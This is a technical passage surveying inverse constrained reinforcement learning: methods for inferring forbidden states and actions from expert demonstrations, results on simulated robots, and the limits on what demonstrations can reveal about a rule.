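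A preference for small rules makes the inferred rule more likely to permit something forbidden. For a robot working near people, that may be worse than forbidding something permitted. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) guards against this mistake by letting the user choose a confidence level, then looking for a rule that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. Liu and colleagues explain that the user can also use this method to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses uncertainty about the rule to decide which demonstrations to collect next. It draws possible rules from a probability distribution and uses them to find informative new tasks for the expert.

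### People walking around an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry also tried their algorithm on 16 volunteers, who walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal with an obstacle in between. They divided the floor into cells one foot square and converted each walk into a path through the cells. Rather than guess the walkers' reward, they first inferred one based on distance from recordings of people crossing the empty floor. The algorithm then used the recordings with the obstacle to infer which cells were forbidden, with the same threshold of 0.1.

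The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor but left some of its cells unmarked. The bans it chose already made those cells unlikely destinations, so banning them too would have improved the fit too little to pass the threshold. It also wrongly banned three cells of open floor. A lower threshold would have completed the obstacle, but at the risk of more false bans.

*Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020) compares the walks with the model's predictions under the true obstacle and under the inferred one. The inferred obstacle, with its three mistakes, matched the walks better because it moved more of the predicted traffic to the left, so the false bans were not simply noise. Scobee concludes that the algorithm did what it was designed to do, and that something outside the model may have influenced how people walked. The algorithm could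 improve its predictions only by adding bans, so it would have represented any preference for the left side as forbidden floor on the right. The most probable rule was partly false even in this favourable case, with one obstacle, one pair of endpoints and a reward learned from the same task.

### When outcomes depend on chance

The formula for P(ξ) is exact only if each action has one certain result. Otherwise it treats good luck as though the expert could choose it. Suppose the driver can take either the ring road, worth 9, or a short cut over a level crossing, worth 12 if the gate is open and 4 if it is closed. The gate is open half the time, so the short cut is worth 8 on average, and a sensible driver would usually prefer the ring road.

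If the observer applies the exponential to whole trajectories and weights each result by its probability, the short cut gets ½e¹² + ½e⁴, about 81,400, and the ring road gets e⁹, about 8,100. The model then gives the short cut a 91% probability. A single trip on the ring road would therefore give a likelihood ratio of 11 in favour of a ban on the crossing, even though the driver gave up no expected reward by going that way.

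McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, correct this by using causal entropy, which measures only the randomness in the expert's choices and excludes the randomness in what follows from them. The expert chooses each action knowing what has happened so far but not what will happen next. For an action a in state s, their model calculates

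Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over the possible next states, and the sum covers the permitted actions. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. The probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Because the model averages over luck before it applies the exponential, the short cut is worth 8 and gets 27% of the trips. The likelihood ratio for a ban falls from 11 to 1.4. If every outcome is certain, the new model gives the same probabilities as the old one.

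Chance also makes a hard ban on a state difficult to obey. A driver on an icy road may slide into a forbidden lane. McPherson and colleagues therefore give each forbidden state x a tolerance ψ(x), and the expert may take an action only if its chance of leading to x is at most ψ(x). A tolerance of 0 forbids any risk, and a tolerance of 1 imposes no restriction. Actions need no tolerance, since the expert controls them completely.

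The observer estimates ψ(x) as the highest chance of entering x that the expert accepted in any demonstration, and raises it if necessary so that every state that could lead to x keeps at least one permitted action. A lower value would conflict with the demonstrations, and a higher one would reduce the likelihood because it forbids less. If the expert had few occasions to take risks, the estimate will usually make them look more cautious than they are.

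McPherson and colleagues tested the method with 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid. Each move had a 10% chance of slipping in a random wrong direction, and the traveller was imperfect in the way the model assumes. The first five bans the algorithm chose were correct, though the gains shrank after the fourth. The sixth, on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, was false. The tolerance was 0.25 for every true and candidate ban on a state, so the test did not show how well the method recovers an unknown tolerance. The correction adds little computation, because one backward pass calculates the effect of every candidate ban at once.

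In the model, experts still judge a gamble by its average reward. McPherson and colleagues suggest that models of how people respond to risk might describe human experts better, and leave this for later work. If the level crossing averaged 9.5 instead of 8, a driver who hates being late might still take the ring road every day, and the observer would gradually become convinced that the crossing was forbidden.

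## Learning rules with neural networks and several tasks

The methods described so far check candidate bans one at a time, which works on a grid but not for most robots. A simulated four-legged "ant", a common test robot, has 27 numbers describing its state and eight motors that can each take any setting within a range. Methods that represent the rule as a neural network use reinforcement learning to find the better options the expert passed up, because a learner trained only for reward will find ways to earn more reward than the expert did.

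### The alternating loop

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the approach with two bridges. An agent earns more reward by taking the lower one, but in the real world a lion lives there. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained in it takes the lower bridge, while the expert takes the upper one. The method has to learn from this difference that the lower bridge is off limits.

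The network, ζ, takes a state and an action and outputs the estimated probability that the action is allowed. Training repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while obeying the current rule.
2. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
3. Adjust the network to raise ζ for the steps the expert takes and lower it for the steps the policy takes.
4. Go back to the first step with the new rule.

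The third step comes from the likelihood formula of Scobee and Sastry, with ζ in place of a fixed list of bans. The direction in which to change the network is

(average of ∇ log ζ over the expert's trajectories) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's trajectories),

where log ζ for a trajectory is the sum over its steps, and ∇ is the change in the network's settings that increases it fastest. If the expert and the policy take a step equally often, the two terms cancel. The network therefore learns to forbid only what the policy does more often than the expert. With β = 1 and no rule, the policy for the van would use Market Street on 72% of trips and the driver never does, so the first updates mostly lower ζ for Market Street.

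To make the policy obey the rule, training subtracts λ times the amount of rule-breaking from the reward. Training raises λ while the amount of rule-breaking is above a set limit and lowers it otherwise. The output of ζ is never exactly 1, so every policy breaks the rule slightly and none could meet a limit of zero. The method therefore uses a very small limit.

Training a new policy takes the most time, so the method updates the network several times before each retraining. To correct for the outdated trajectories, it weights each step by the ratio of the new ζ to the old one. These weights become less reliable as the rule changes, so the method stops updating the network and retrains the policy when its estimate of the mismatch grows too large. A sparsity penalty pulls ζ towards 1.

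This method judges a trajectory by multiplying ζ over all its steps. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, argue that this can make the learner too cautious or too willing to take risks. One doubtful step can rule out a whole trajectory, and small doubts add up, so that a hundred steps with ζ = 0.99 give a product of only 0.37. But a large enough reward can still lead the learner through states where ζ is near 0.5 and the danger is unknown. Papadopoulos and Vouros instead value each step separately and try to keep the value of actions in unfamiliar states below that of the nearest demonstrated action. Their method produces a cautious policy but does not try to recover the rule.

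### A game with a guarantee

Kim and colleagues describe the loop as a game between two programs. The policy player looks for the policy with the highest reward that breaks the current rule no more than the expert does. The constraint player then chooses the rule c that best separates the policies from the expert, by maximising the average of

J(πⱼ, c) − J(π_E, c)

over all the policies πⱼ so far, minus a term that keeps the choice stable. Here J(π, c) is the total harm under rule c on an average run of policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy. The average has to include earlier policies. A constraint player that looked only at the latest one might ban Market Street, see the van move to the canal road, ban that instead, and reopen Market Street.

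After enough rounds, at least one of the rules yields a policy π for which

J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r) and J(π, c*) − J(π_E, c*) ≤ ε̄T,

where r is the reward, c* is the true rule and T is the number of steps in a run. The constraint player's average regret, ε̄, measures how much better it would have done per step by playing the best single rule throughout. Standard algorithms for choosing c make ε̄ shrink towards zero as the rounds continue. If ε̄ is 0.001 and a run has 1,000 steps, the policy does at most one unit more harm per run than the expert.

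The reward half of the guarantee holds because the limit on rule-breaking is always set at the expert's own level. The expert's policy is therefore permitted in every round, and the best permitted policy earns at least as much reward. The other half concerns how much the policies break the true rule. If they broke it much more than the expert did, the constraint player could have scored well by playing the true rule in every round, so its regret would be large. Since its regret is small, the policies on average break the true rule at most slightly more than the expert does, and at least one policy does no worse than that average.

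Neither half requires the expert to be optimal. Both still work for a driver who obeys the rules but often picks a poor lawful route, a case in which the proof by contradiction fails. The theorem does assume that the true rule is among the candidates, that the policy player always finds the best permitted policy, and that the expert's averages are known exactly. It also guarantees only that a good rule appears somewhere in the sequence. In practice, Kim and colleagues choose a rule from the sequence by testing on held-out data.

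Kim and colleagues tried the game on the simulated ant, which earns reward by moving in one direction. One hidden rule capped its speed, and another kept it on one side of a slanted line. In both cases the learned limit converged to the true one, and the policy matched the expert's reward and safety. The learner considered only linear rules on the relevant quantity, speed or position, which made the task easier. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer recovered the exact rule, but its policy earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

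### Why one task leads to too many bans

Like the likelihood method, the game tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Reinforcement learning algorithms often reward some randomness, so the policy occasionally goes everywhere it can. The constraint player therefore gains by banning any place the expert never visits, such as the canal road.

This does no harm on the original delivery, where the driver would avoid the canal road anyway. But the learned rule would stop the van from serving a boatyard on the canal, even though the road is open. Kim and colleagues correct this by learning from several tasks that have different rewards but share one rule. If another driver delivers to the boatyard by the canal road, no rule that forbids the road can fit both sets of demonstrations. If that driver also detours around Market Street, the learned rule still forbids Market Street.

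Their multi-task method first discards every rule that any expert breaks. It then trains one policy for each task under a common rule, and chooses the rule that maximises the total difference between policies and experts across tasks. The learner has to know the reward for each task. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* relaxes this requirement by inferring the experts' individual preferences together with the rule they share.

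Kim and colleagues tested the method in a maze with ten tasks. In each task, the ant started at the top or bottom left and had to reach a cell in the right-hand column. The learner trained in a version of the maze where the ant could walk through the walls, so it had to infer them from the experts' detours. A network trained on one task inferred walls that weren't there and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. It also didn't work to learn ten rules separately and then average them or take the strictest value for each cell. With all ten tasks in one game, the policies matched the experts' reward and safety after one round, and later rounds recovered most of the maze.

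They also prove a guarantee for tasks the learner has never seen, if these are drawn at random from the same population as the training tasks. With enough training tasks, the learned policies are on average nearly as rewarding and safe as the experts'. The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, but halving the permitted error quadruples it. Because the guarantee covers only the average, a policy could still behave badly on a rare type of task.

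David Lindner and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative at about the same time. Their learner may only mix behaviours that the experts have already shown, and it treats everything else as unsafe. This does not require knowing the expert's reward, but Kim and colleagues object that such a learner may perform very poorly on a new task.

### Learning from stored data

The alternating loop learns what to forbid by running policies that may break the true rule, which is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real machine. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) avoids new trials by working from recordings. Its method, ICSDICE, estimates a mix of behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert's, and uses that estimate to infer the rule.

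Zhang and colleagues point out that ICSDICE still needs recordings of behaviour that may break the rule. On the simulated robots, it learns from 50,000 steps by the expert and another 200,000 by less careful policies, which somebody has to collect. In October 2026, they published CF-KKT, a method that infers the rule from the expert's recordings alone.

The method first trains a network to predict how each action changes the robot's state. It then adds random noise to the expert's actions in 24-step stretches of the demonstrations, producing 64 variants of each stretch. The network predicts where each variant would lead, so the robot never has to carry it out. The method keeps the variants that beat the expert's actions in the comparison from Lemma 1, and trains a second network, the rule, to forbid them.

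The comparison has to cover several steps because a change in the actions may take time to break a rule. One test robot, the half-cheetah, must not go too far backwards. None of the variants the method kept had broken this rule after one step, but 83% were breaking it at the last step. Training marks a whole variant as forbidden, even though as few as one of its steps may be forbidden. In the tests, between 75% and 100% of the steps in these variants were forbidden.

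Variants that beat the expert can only ever be a reason to forbid more. To counterbalance them, Zhang and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for whether a point is the best one within a boundary. Suppose c(x) is negative where the rule allows x, zero at the boundary and positive beyond it. Leaving out the terms for the robot's movement, the best allowed point satisfies

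∇r(x) = λ∇c(x), with λ ≥ 0 and λc(x) = 0.

∇r is the direction in which reward rises fastest, ∇c is the direction in which c rises fastest, and λ is how strongly the rule restricts the expert. If x is inside the boundary, λ is zero and no small change would improve the reward. If λ is positive, x is on the boundary and reward rises fastest straight across it. For example, a driver in a hurry who keeps to exactly 100 km/h on an empty road is probably at a speed limit. The method trains the rule to fit these conditions at the expert's steps while still allowing those steps.

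### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT in four mazes with forbidden regions of different shapes. They measured overlap as the area shared by the true and learned regions, divided by the total area they cover together. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE averaged 0.425. For every method, they marked the highest-scoring 15% of the floor as forbidden, so the comparison shows how well each method located the region but not whether it got the size right.

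They then planned routes using the learned maps. The share of time spent in the forbidden region fell in all four mazes, for example from 17.4% with ICSDICE to 4.2% in one and from 14.0% to 8.0% in another. The controller caused some breaches by cutting corners, since even a planner with the true map spent up to 6% of the time in the forbidden region.

On five simulated robots, policies trained with CF-KKT broke the hidden rule 34.6% to 96.8% less often than those trained with ICSDICE. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that broke the rule.

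| Robot and hidden rule | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, limit on forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| Half-cheetah, limit on moving backwards | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker, limit on forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

The results varied a lot between the ten training runs. For the half-cheetah, the difference of 29 steps is smaller than the standard deviation of either method (59 for ICSDICE and 49 for CF-KKT), so it could be due to chance. CF-KKT also earned more reward than ICSDICE on the ant with limited joint speeds and on the hopper. On the other robots, it was safer but earned less reward.

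Zhang and colleagues learned the rule in these tests only from lawful recordings. To follow the same procedure as ICSDICE, they trained the policies on both these and the recordings of less careful behaviour, after removing the steps that the learned rule marked as forbidden. The tests therefore don't show how well a robot would do if nobody had ever recorded a breach.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the rule with each kind of evidence separately. With only the better-scoring variants, it forbade every step in the less careful recordings, and the resulting policies earned very little reward. The half-cheetah and the walker never broke the rule because they hardly did anything. With only the KKT conditions, the rule was too permissive on four of the five robots. Combining the two worked much better, though on every robot the rule still allowed fewer of the recorded steps than it should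 have. On the hopper, it allowed 24% of them instead of 45%.

When the form of the rule is known and only a number is missing, a simpler version of the method needs very little data. From a single demonstration, it estimated the half-cheetah's backward limit as −2.98 (the true value was −3). Its estimate for an ant with the same limit was much less accurate, at −2.05. Zhang and colleagues link this larger error to a demonstration that fits the optimality conditions less well.

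Zhang and colleagues list several limitations. Users must adjust the balance between the parts of the training objective for each environment and know the reward as a smooth function. The KKT part treats each step separately, although the exact conditions link every step to the next. When they tried the exact version, training failed numerically on two robots and the reward collapsed on the others. The variants also depend on the accuracy of the movement predictions, which may be poor away from the demonstrations.

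Replacing the known reward with a learned one made the results worse on most robots. The half-cheetah's breaches rose from 54 steps to 134. They fell to 51 when the learned reward also matched the true reward's slope, but an observer who knows that slope already knows nearly everything about the reward.

### Whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is enough

All the neural methods that use a separate weight λ must learn the rule, its weight and the policy. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth asked whether the weight is necessary. The policy's objective is r − λc, so a network that can represent c at any scale can learn the product λc directly as a single penalty. They prove that the problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with the known reward r as a fixed part of the inferred reward.

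They compared this simpler approach with the standard loop on five simulated robots, most of which had a limit on their position. Even a basic version broke the rule less often than the standard loop. With a few additions, such as a term that keeps the penalty near zero on the expert's steps, it also earned significantly more reward before the first breach. In another test on the half-cheetah, 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's runs broke the rule. Both approaches still kept breaches near zero, and the simpler one earned significantly more reward only in the 20% case.

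Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is always better. Their results varied widely between training runs, and the two approaches used different algorithms to train the policy, which may explain some of the difference. The proof also covers only one task at a time. Kim and colleagues say that applying inverse reinforcement learning to the combined data is not enough in the multi-task game, because each task has its own weight.

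The main objection is that a penalty may fail in a new environment, as when roadworks made Market Street worth its penalty of 2 points. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) confirm that a penalty is easier to learn. Their upper bound on the number of samples is higher for an explicit rule by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 when γ = 0.99, though a gap between upper bounds may overstate the difference in practice. But they also prove that a learned hard rule keeps the agent out of any forbidden area that the old and new environments share, whatever the new rewards are, whereas larger rewards or a change in how the agent moves can outweigh a penalty.

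They tested both on four small grids. In the new environments, the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the chance of a random move doubled to 10%. Policies with the old penalty entered forbidden cells, while policies with the learned rule avoided them and earned about as much as the expert. The advantage is smaller for soft constraints, because an agent can make up for harm in one place by avoiding it elsewhere. An explicit soft rule no longer guarantees safety, but it still works better than a penalty when rewards change.

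Hugessen and colleagues argued that their simpler method loses nothing in transfer, because a user can treat the learned penalty as a constraint on the new task and find a new weight for it. This does not contradict the results of Yue and colleagues, who kept the penalty at its old size. A robot that stays on the same task can use the simpler method as it is, but a robot given a new task needs to enforce the rule separately from the reward.

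A change in how the robot moves can make even an explicit rule wrong. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), these methods approximate the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the set of failures. A van heading for a wall and too close to stop has not crashed yet, but a careful driver never gets into that position, so the learned rule forbids it too. The same rule would be too strict for a van with better brakes, and it would allow a van with worse brakes into positions from which it could no longer stop.

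For the same van, however, a warning before the point of no return is useful. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a learned rule to train a safety filter, which changes a controller's commands only when they would put the system in danger. In four simulated systems, the filter did better than two earlier methods and about as well as one trained with the true safety labels. The method assumes the expert departs from the controller's usual behaviour only for safety, so it may forbid safe states if the expert has another reason.

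To make a rule less dependent on one vehicle, *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* suggests collecting demonstrations from systems that move differently, learning a rule from each, and forbidding only the states that all the rules forbid. With vans of different braking power, the combined rule would not forbid positions that are dangerous only for vans with weak brakes. A van with weak brakes would then need its own stopping distance added back to use the rule safely.

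## What forgone options cannot reveal about a rule

Suppose every premise of the inference holds. The van's driver always picks the best lawful route, and the observer knows the driver's goal and has an accurate map and unlimited recorded trips. The observer may still be unable to work out the rule, because different rules can produce the same trips. A rule is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Liu and colleagues note that the true rule is generally not identifiable from an expert's lawful behaviour.

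### Proof stops near the edge

Chou and colleagues show that if a robot moves at most Δx metres per step, an observer can prove that a state is forbidden only if it lies within Δx metres of the edge of the forbidden region. The observer cannot prove that states deeper inside are forbidden, however many demonstrations it sees.

An observer can conclude that a particular state on a forgone path is forbidden only if the observer knows from other demonstrations that every other state on the path is allowed. The forbidden state is then one step from the allowed state before it, so it is at most Δx, the longest distance one step can cover, from an allowed state.

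Combining several ambiguous forgone paths still cannot prove that any particular cell is forbidden. Suppose one path shows that cell a or cell b is forbidden, and another shows that b or c is. Forbidding b alone would explain both paths, but so would forbidding a and c. The observer can conclude that b is forbidden only if some path crosses b and no other doubtful cell. Otherwise, forbidding all the other doubtful cells would explain the evidence with b left open.

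A robot that moves at up to 1 metre per second might be forbidden to enter a square of floor 10 metres on each side. If it moves in half-second steps, the most it can travel in one step, Δx, is 0.5 metres. The observer can then prove at most that a border strip is forbidden, which covers 19 of the 100 square metres. With ten steps per second, the strip shrinks to about 4 square metres. In continuous time, the observer can prove only that the edge is forbidden, because any path into the interior has to cross the edge first, and that crossing alone could be the violation. The robot's detours would be the same whether the rule forbade the whole square or only its edge.

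Chou and colleagues can still mark states in the interior of the forbidden region if they check a continuous path only at intervals. The inferred region may then extend into allowed states, by at most the distance the robot could travel during the altered stretch of path.

An observer can infer more if it already knows what kind of rule to look for. In another example, a robot slips on steep ground, and the observer knows the slope everywhere and that the rule forbids certain slopes rather than certain places. From one demonstration, the method recovered the exact limit, a slope of 0.05, which also applies to hillsides that no path came near.

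Even within the border strip, how much the observer can infer depends on the expert's goal. If the expert wants the shortest path and the route runs along a straight wall, cutting into the wall at a single point would not shorten it. The observer can therefore prove something about an obstacle's corners but nothing about its long straight sides. For the same reason, two cells on the 5-by-5 grid stayed undecided even though both were within one step of the edge.

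How the machine can move also limits what can be inferred about the rule. If only one sequence of controls leads from the start to the goal, as for a train on a single track, the expert has no alternative to forgo.

### Rules that cost the expert nothing

A rule changes an optimal expert's behaviour only if breaking it would give a better result. If the town banned vans from the 15-minute lane through the hills, an observer could not learn of the ban by watching a driver in a hurry, however many trips the driver made, because the driver would take a faster permitted route anyway.

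*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* builds this limit into its definition of a possible rule. The method treats any action that would have earned less than the expert's own choice as allowed, because a ban on it isn't needed to explain the expert's behaviour. In two of the paper's four test grids, the learned rule never fully matched the true one because it missed forbidden cells that the expert had nothing to gain by entering.

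The omission is harmless as long as the van makes the same delivery under the same conditions. But if floods close the ring road and the canal road, a learner that has inferred only the ban on Market Street will send the van up the lane.

One remedy is to give the expert a task in which following the rule would mean giving up a better option. If a driver has a delivery at the far end of the lane and still goes the long way round, the detour provides the missing evidence. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* presents automatic task selection as a way to avoid the many demonstrations that existing methods may need.

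A rule that reduces the expert's reward only slightly is detectable, but the observer may need a great deal of data. The exploration paper gives an upper bound on the number of samples, where each sample records what an action led to and what the expert would do. The bound grows with the inverse square of the smallest non-zero difference in reward between any action and the expert's own choice. If that difference is 6 seconds instead of a minute, the bound is about a hundred times higher. The bound also rises steeply with γ, the weight the expert gives to later rewards. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the paper's basic bound by about a million if nothing else changes. The paper does not prove a lower bound, so a better method might need far fewer samples.

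These samples let the observer estimate the set of rules that fit the expert's behaviour. More samples make that estimate more accurate, but they do not help the observer choose a rule from the set.

### How many experts would settle the rule

Kim and colleagues ask when demonstrations of different tasks would leave only one possible rule. They describe each expert by a table that lists how often the expert takes each action in each state. The rule is a table of the same size that lists how much harm each action does in each state. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding the results gives the expert's total harm.

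If the rule keeps an expert from earning a higher reward, the expert does exactly as much harm as the rule allows. Each such expert therefore provides one equation about the unknown harms. The observer needs as many experts as there are unknowns, which is |S| × |A| for |S| states and |A| actions.

A 5-by-5 grid with eight moves from each cell has 25 × 8 = 200 state-action pairs, so determining the rule would take 200 experts. Each expert must be optimal, and the rule must prevent each from doing better, so a driver whose best route is lawful anyway does not count. No expert's behavior can be a mixture of the others'. For example, a driver who follows one colleague's routine on half of all days and another's on the rest adds nothing. A 9-by-9 grid would need 648 experts. The simulated ant would need infinitely many because its state and motor settings vary continuously.

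Even this count is slightly too optimistic. The entries in every expert's table add up to the same total, so adding the same amount of harm to every state-action pair would raise every expert's harm equally. The proof relies on differences between experts, so it cannot detect such a change. At best, we can learn from the experts how policies compare in harm, but not how harmful each action is.

Kim and colleagues call exact recovery a red herring in large part because of these demands. Exact recovery requires knowing the harm of every action in every state, including states the learner will never have a reason to enter. Papadopoulos and Vouros make the related argument that the field's methods aim to find a policy that makes the demonstrations more likely, and do not really aim to reveal the rule behind them.

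Someone who wants to use the learned rule as a map of closed roads, however, needs the rule itself.

### The wall and the stopping distance

Demonstrations can also leave it unclear whether the expert is avoiding a violation, such as hitting a wall, or a position that would lead to one, such as a van being too close to the wall to stop. Control engineers use the term *backward reachable tube* for the set of all states from which a violation is unavoidable, including the violations themselves.

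Mohamad Qadri and colleagues prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that a driver who avoids the wall and a driver who avoids the whole tube have the same best policies. Every state in the tube leads to the wall, so a driver who never hits the wall must also stay out of the tube. The wall is part of the tube, so staying out of the tube also means never hitting the wall. Since the two rules permit the same behaviour, no demonstration can distinguish them. The same argument applies to any region that contains the wall and lies inside the tube.

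Their main theorem shows that a learning method like that of Kim and colleagues would mark the full tube as forbidden. The learner starts without a rule, and its training rewards some randomness, so it occasionally reaches every state. If the expert's behaviour is equally varied, the expert reaches every state outside the tube but none inside it. The method then trains a classifier to distinguish the two, using the ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's visits at each state. This ratio is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else, so a perfect classifier would forbid exactly the tube after one round. Real experts do not vary their behaviour this much, but demonstrations of many tasks can together cover the same states.

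Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to get past a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed it around. One version of the car could turn and change speed sharply, while the other had less than half as much control. They learned a rule for each version from about 200 tasks and compared it with a tube they had calculated directly. The learned region and the tube were both close to the obstacle itself for the agile car, and larger for the less agile one. The learned region matched the tube only approximately, which they attributed to gaps in the demonstrations. They add that researchers often test these methods on agile systems, which gives the impression that the methods recover the original rule.

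A learned rule can be safe even for a vehicle with worse brakes than the expert's. If the learned region covers just the wall, a controller that plans ahead will allow for the vehicle's own stopping distance. The vehicle would risk hitting the wall only if its controller checked only its current position. A rule learned from a moderately agile vehicle may even be too strict for a less agile one, because the less agile vehicle's controller adds its own safety margin to the one already in the rule.

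The equipment an expert uses in a demonstration can have a similar effect. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent people who take inefficient routes because the robot's control interface limits what they can do. A robot acting on its own need not share those limits, so the paper aims to free it from them. Its method ignores the expert's actions and learns how close each state is to the goal. It uses this measure to look for better routes, but only in states similar enough to the demonstrations for the measure to be reliable. An observer who sees only the routes cannot tell whether a limit comes from the environment or the controls, or therefore whether the robot should obey it.

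### A ban or a heavy penalty

Forgone options also leave it unclear how strictly a rule applies. A ban on Market Street and a 2-point penalty for using it both explained the same trips until roadworks slowed the ring road. Liu and colleagues give the general version, in which a penalty of 1 + η, for any positive η, reduces the value of Market Street from 10 points to 9 − η, below the ring road's 9.

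If the ring road earns only 9 − 2η in a new task, a learner that has inferred the penalty switches to Market Street, while one that has inferred a ban does not. A very small change can cause the switch. If η is 0.1, the inferred penalty is 1.1 points, and a 12-second delay on the ring road is enough.

The driver's choices show only that the penalty is greater than the largest gain the driver has turned down. If the driver still avoids Market Street on a day when it would save 15 minutes, the penalty must be more than 15 points. Further refusals cannot prove a ban, since a large enough penalty would also explain them.

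In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), David Lindner and colleagues study how to learn constraints when the observer does not know the experts' rewards. Their learner may only mix behaviours that experts have already shown. They prove that inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee safety in this setting, but that their learned constraints can. Kim and colleagues point out that the negative result does not apply to their own multi-task method, which uses a separate weight for each task.

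An explicit ban is safer to transfer, as Yue and colleagues proved for forbidden areas that the old and new environments share. But their theorem counts an action as part of the shared area only if it would have earned more than the expert's choice in both environments. The guarantee therefore does not cover a rule that did not reduce what the expert earned in the old environment. For example, the ban on the hill lane would matter once floods closed the other roads, but the original trips contained no evidence of it.

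A transferred rule can also be safe but far too strict, for example if it forbids everything the expert did not do. Yue and colleagues therefore also ask how well the best behaviour under the true rule scores in the new environment when the learned rule decides the penalties. If it falls short of the highest possible score by a large amount, the learned rule is penalising behaviour that is actually allowed. They prove that the shortfall is at most

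2 × max{½ d² sin²θ, 2ε₁/σ} / k.

Here d is the error in the learned rule, θ measures how much the effects of actions differ between the two environments, and σ and k are constants that depend on the problem. ε₁ is a limit on the shortfall with the new rewards if actions still worked as before. If actions have the same effects in both environments, θ is zero and the first term disappears, so only the change in rewards matters. Otherwise, even a small error in the rule can make the learner's behaviour worse.

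The bound assumes that the true rule is the same in both environments and that every allowed state receives at least some minimum share of visits. A driver who takes the ring road every day violates the second assumption.

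## When the expert had other goals or did not see the option

An expert who always chooses well can still mislead an observer who is wrong about the goal or the options. Suppose a commuter can drive to work by motorway in 40 minutes or along the coast in 50, and takes the coast road every day. A rule may keep the commuter off the motorway, or the commuter may like looking at the sea. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the features in a reward model inevitably miss some of what the expert cared about, so an observer can easily overlook a preference like this.

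### A rule or a taste

Suppose the view is worth 15 minutes to the commuter, who chooses as in the exponential model with β = 1 and one point per minute. Without a ban, the commuter takes the coast road with probability 1/(1 + exp(10 − 15)), or 0.993. With a ban, the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio favoring a ban over a liking for the view is therefore 1.007 for each trip, and a hundred trips raise it only to about 2. An observer who leaves the view out of the model gets a ratio of about 22,000 from a single trip.

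Days when the motorway would save more time provide better evidence. If roadworks lengthen the coast trip to 60 minutes, the motorway saves 20 minutes, which is 5 more than the view is worth. A commuter who is free to use the motorway would nearly always take it, so a single trip along the coast gives a ratio of 149 to 1 in favour of a ban.

The observer rarely knows how much the commuter values the view, so the conclusion also depends on how strong such tastes tend to be. Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a ban. If there is no ban, the value the commuter places on the view, measured in minutes of travel time, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. A commuter who always takes the better route, counting both time and the view, would then choose the coast over a route that is Δ minutes faster with probability exp(−Δ/10). Each row of the table shows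 what the observer should believe after seeing one trip along the coast.

| Minutes the motorway would have saved | Chance that a liking would be strong enough | Chance of a ban after the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 23% |
| 20 | 14% | 45% |
| 40 | 1.8% | 86% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 98% |

These figures depend on very strong tastes being rare. Someone who is terrified of motorways may avoid them for almost any saving, so a larger saving does not help the observer tell the fear from a rule. Confusing the two hardly affects predictions of what that driver will do, but it matters a great deal when applying the inferred rule to other drivers.

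Removing the suspected motive is sometimes easier. The sea is invisible at night, so a commuter who takes the coast road for the view should switch to the motorway after dark, while one who must not use the motorway will stay on the coast road. The observer has to think of the motive before testing it. Methods that choose the expert's next task could look for tasks where the motive is absent. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* presents one such method, but it does not try to learn the expert's reward.

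### Learning the reward and the rule together

Some methods try to learn the reward and the rule from the same demonstrations. This is difficult because, as Liu and colleagues note, infinitely many combinations of reward and constraint can fit the same behaviour. For example, any liking worth more than 10 minutes explains the commuter's usual trips if there is no ban, and any liking at all explains them if there is one. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) concludes that a method for learning both would need a way to prefer some combinations over others. Existing methods do this by making further assumptions.

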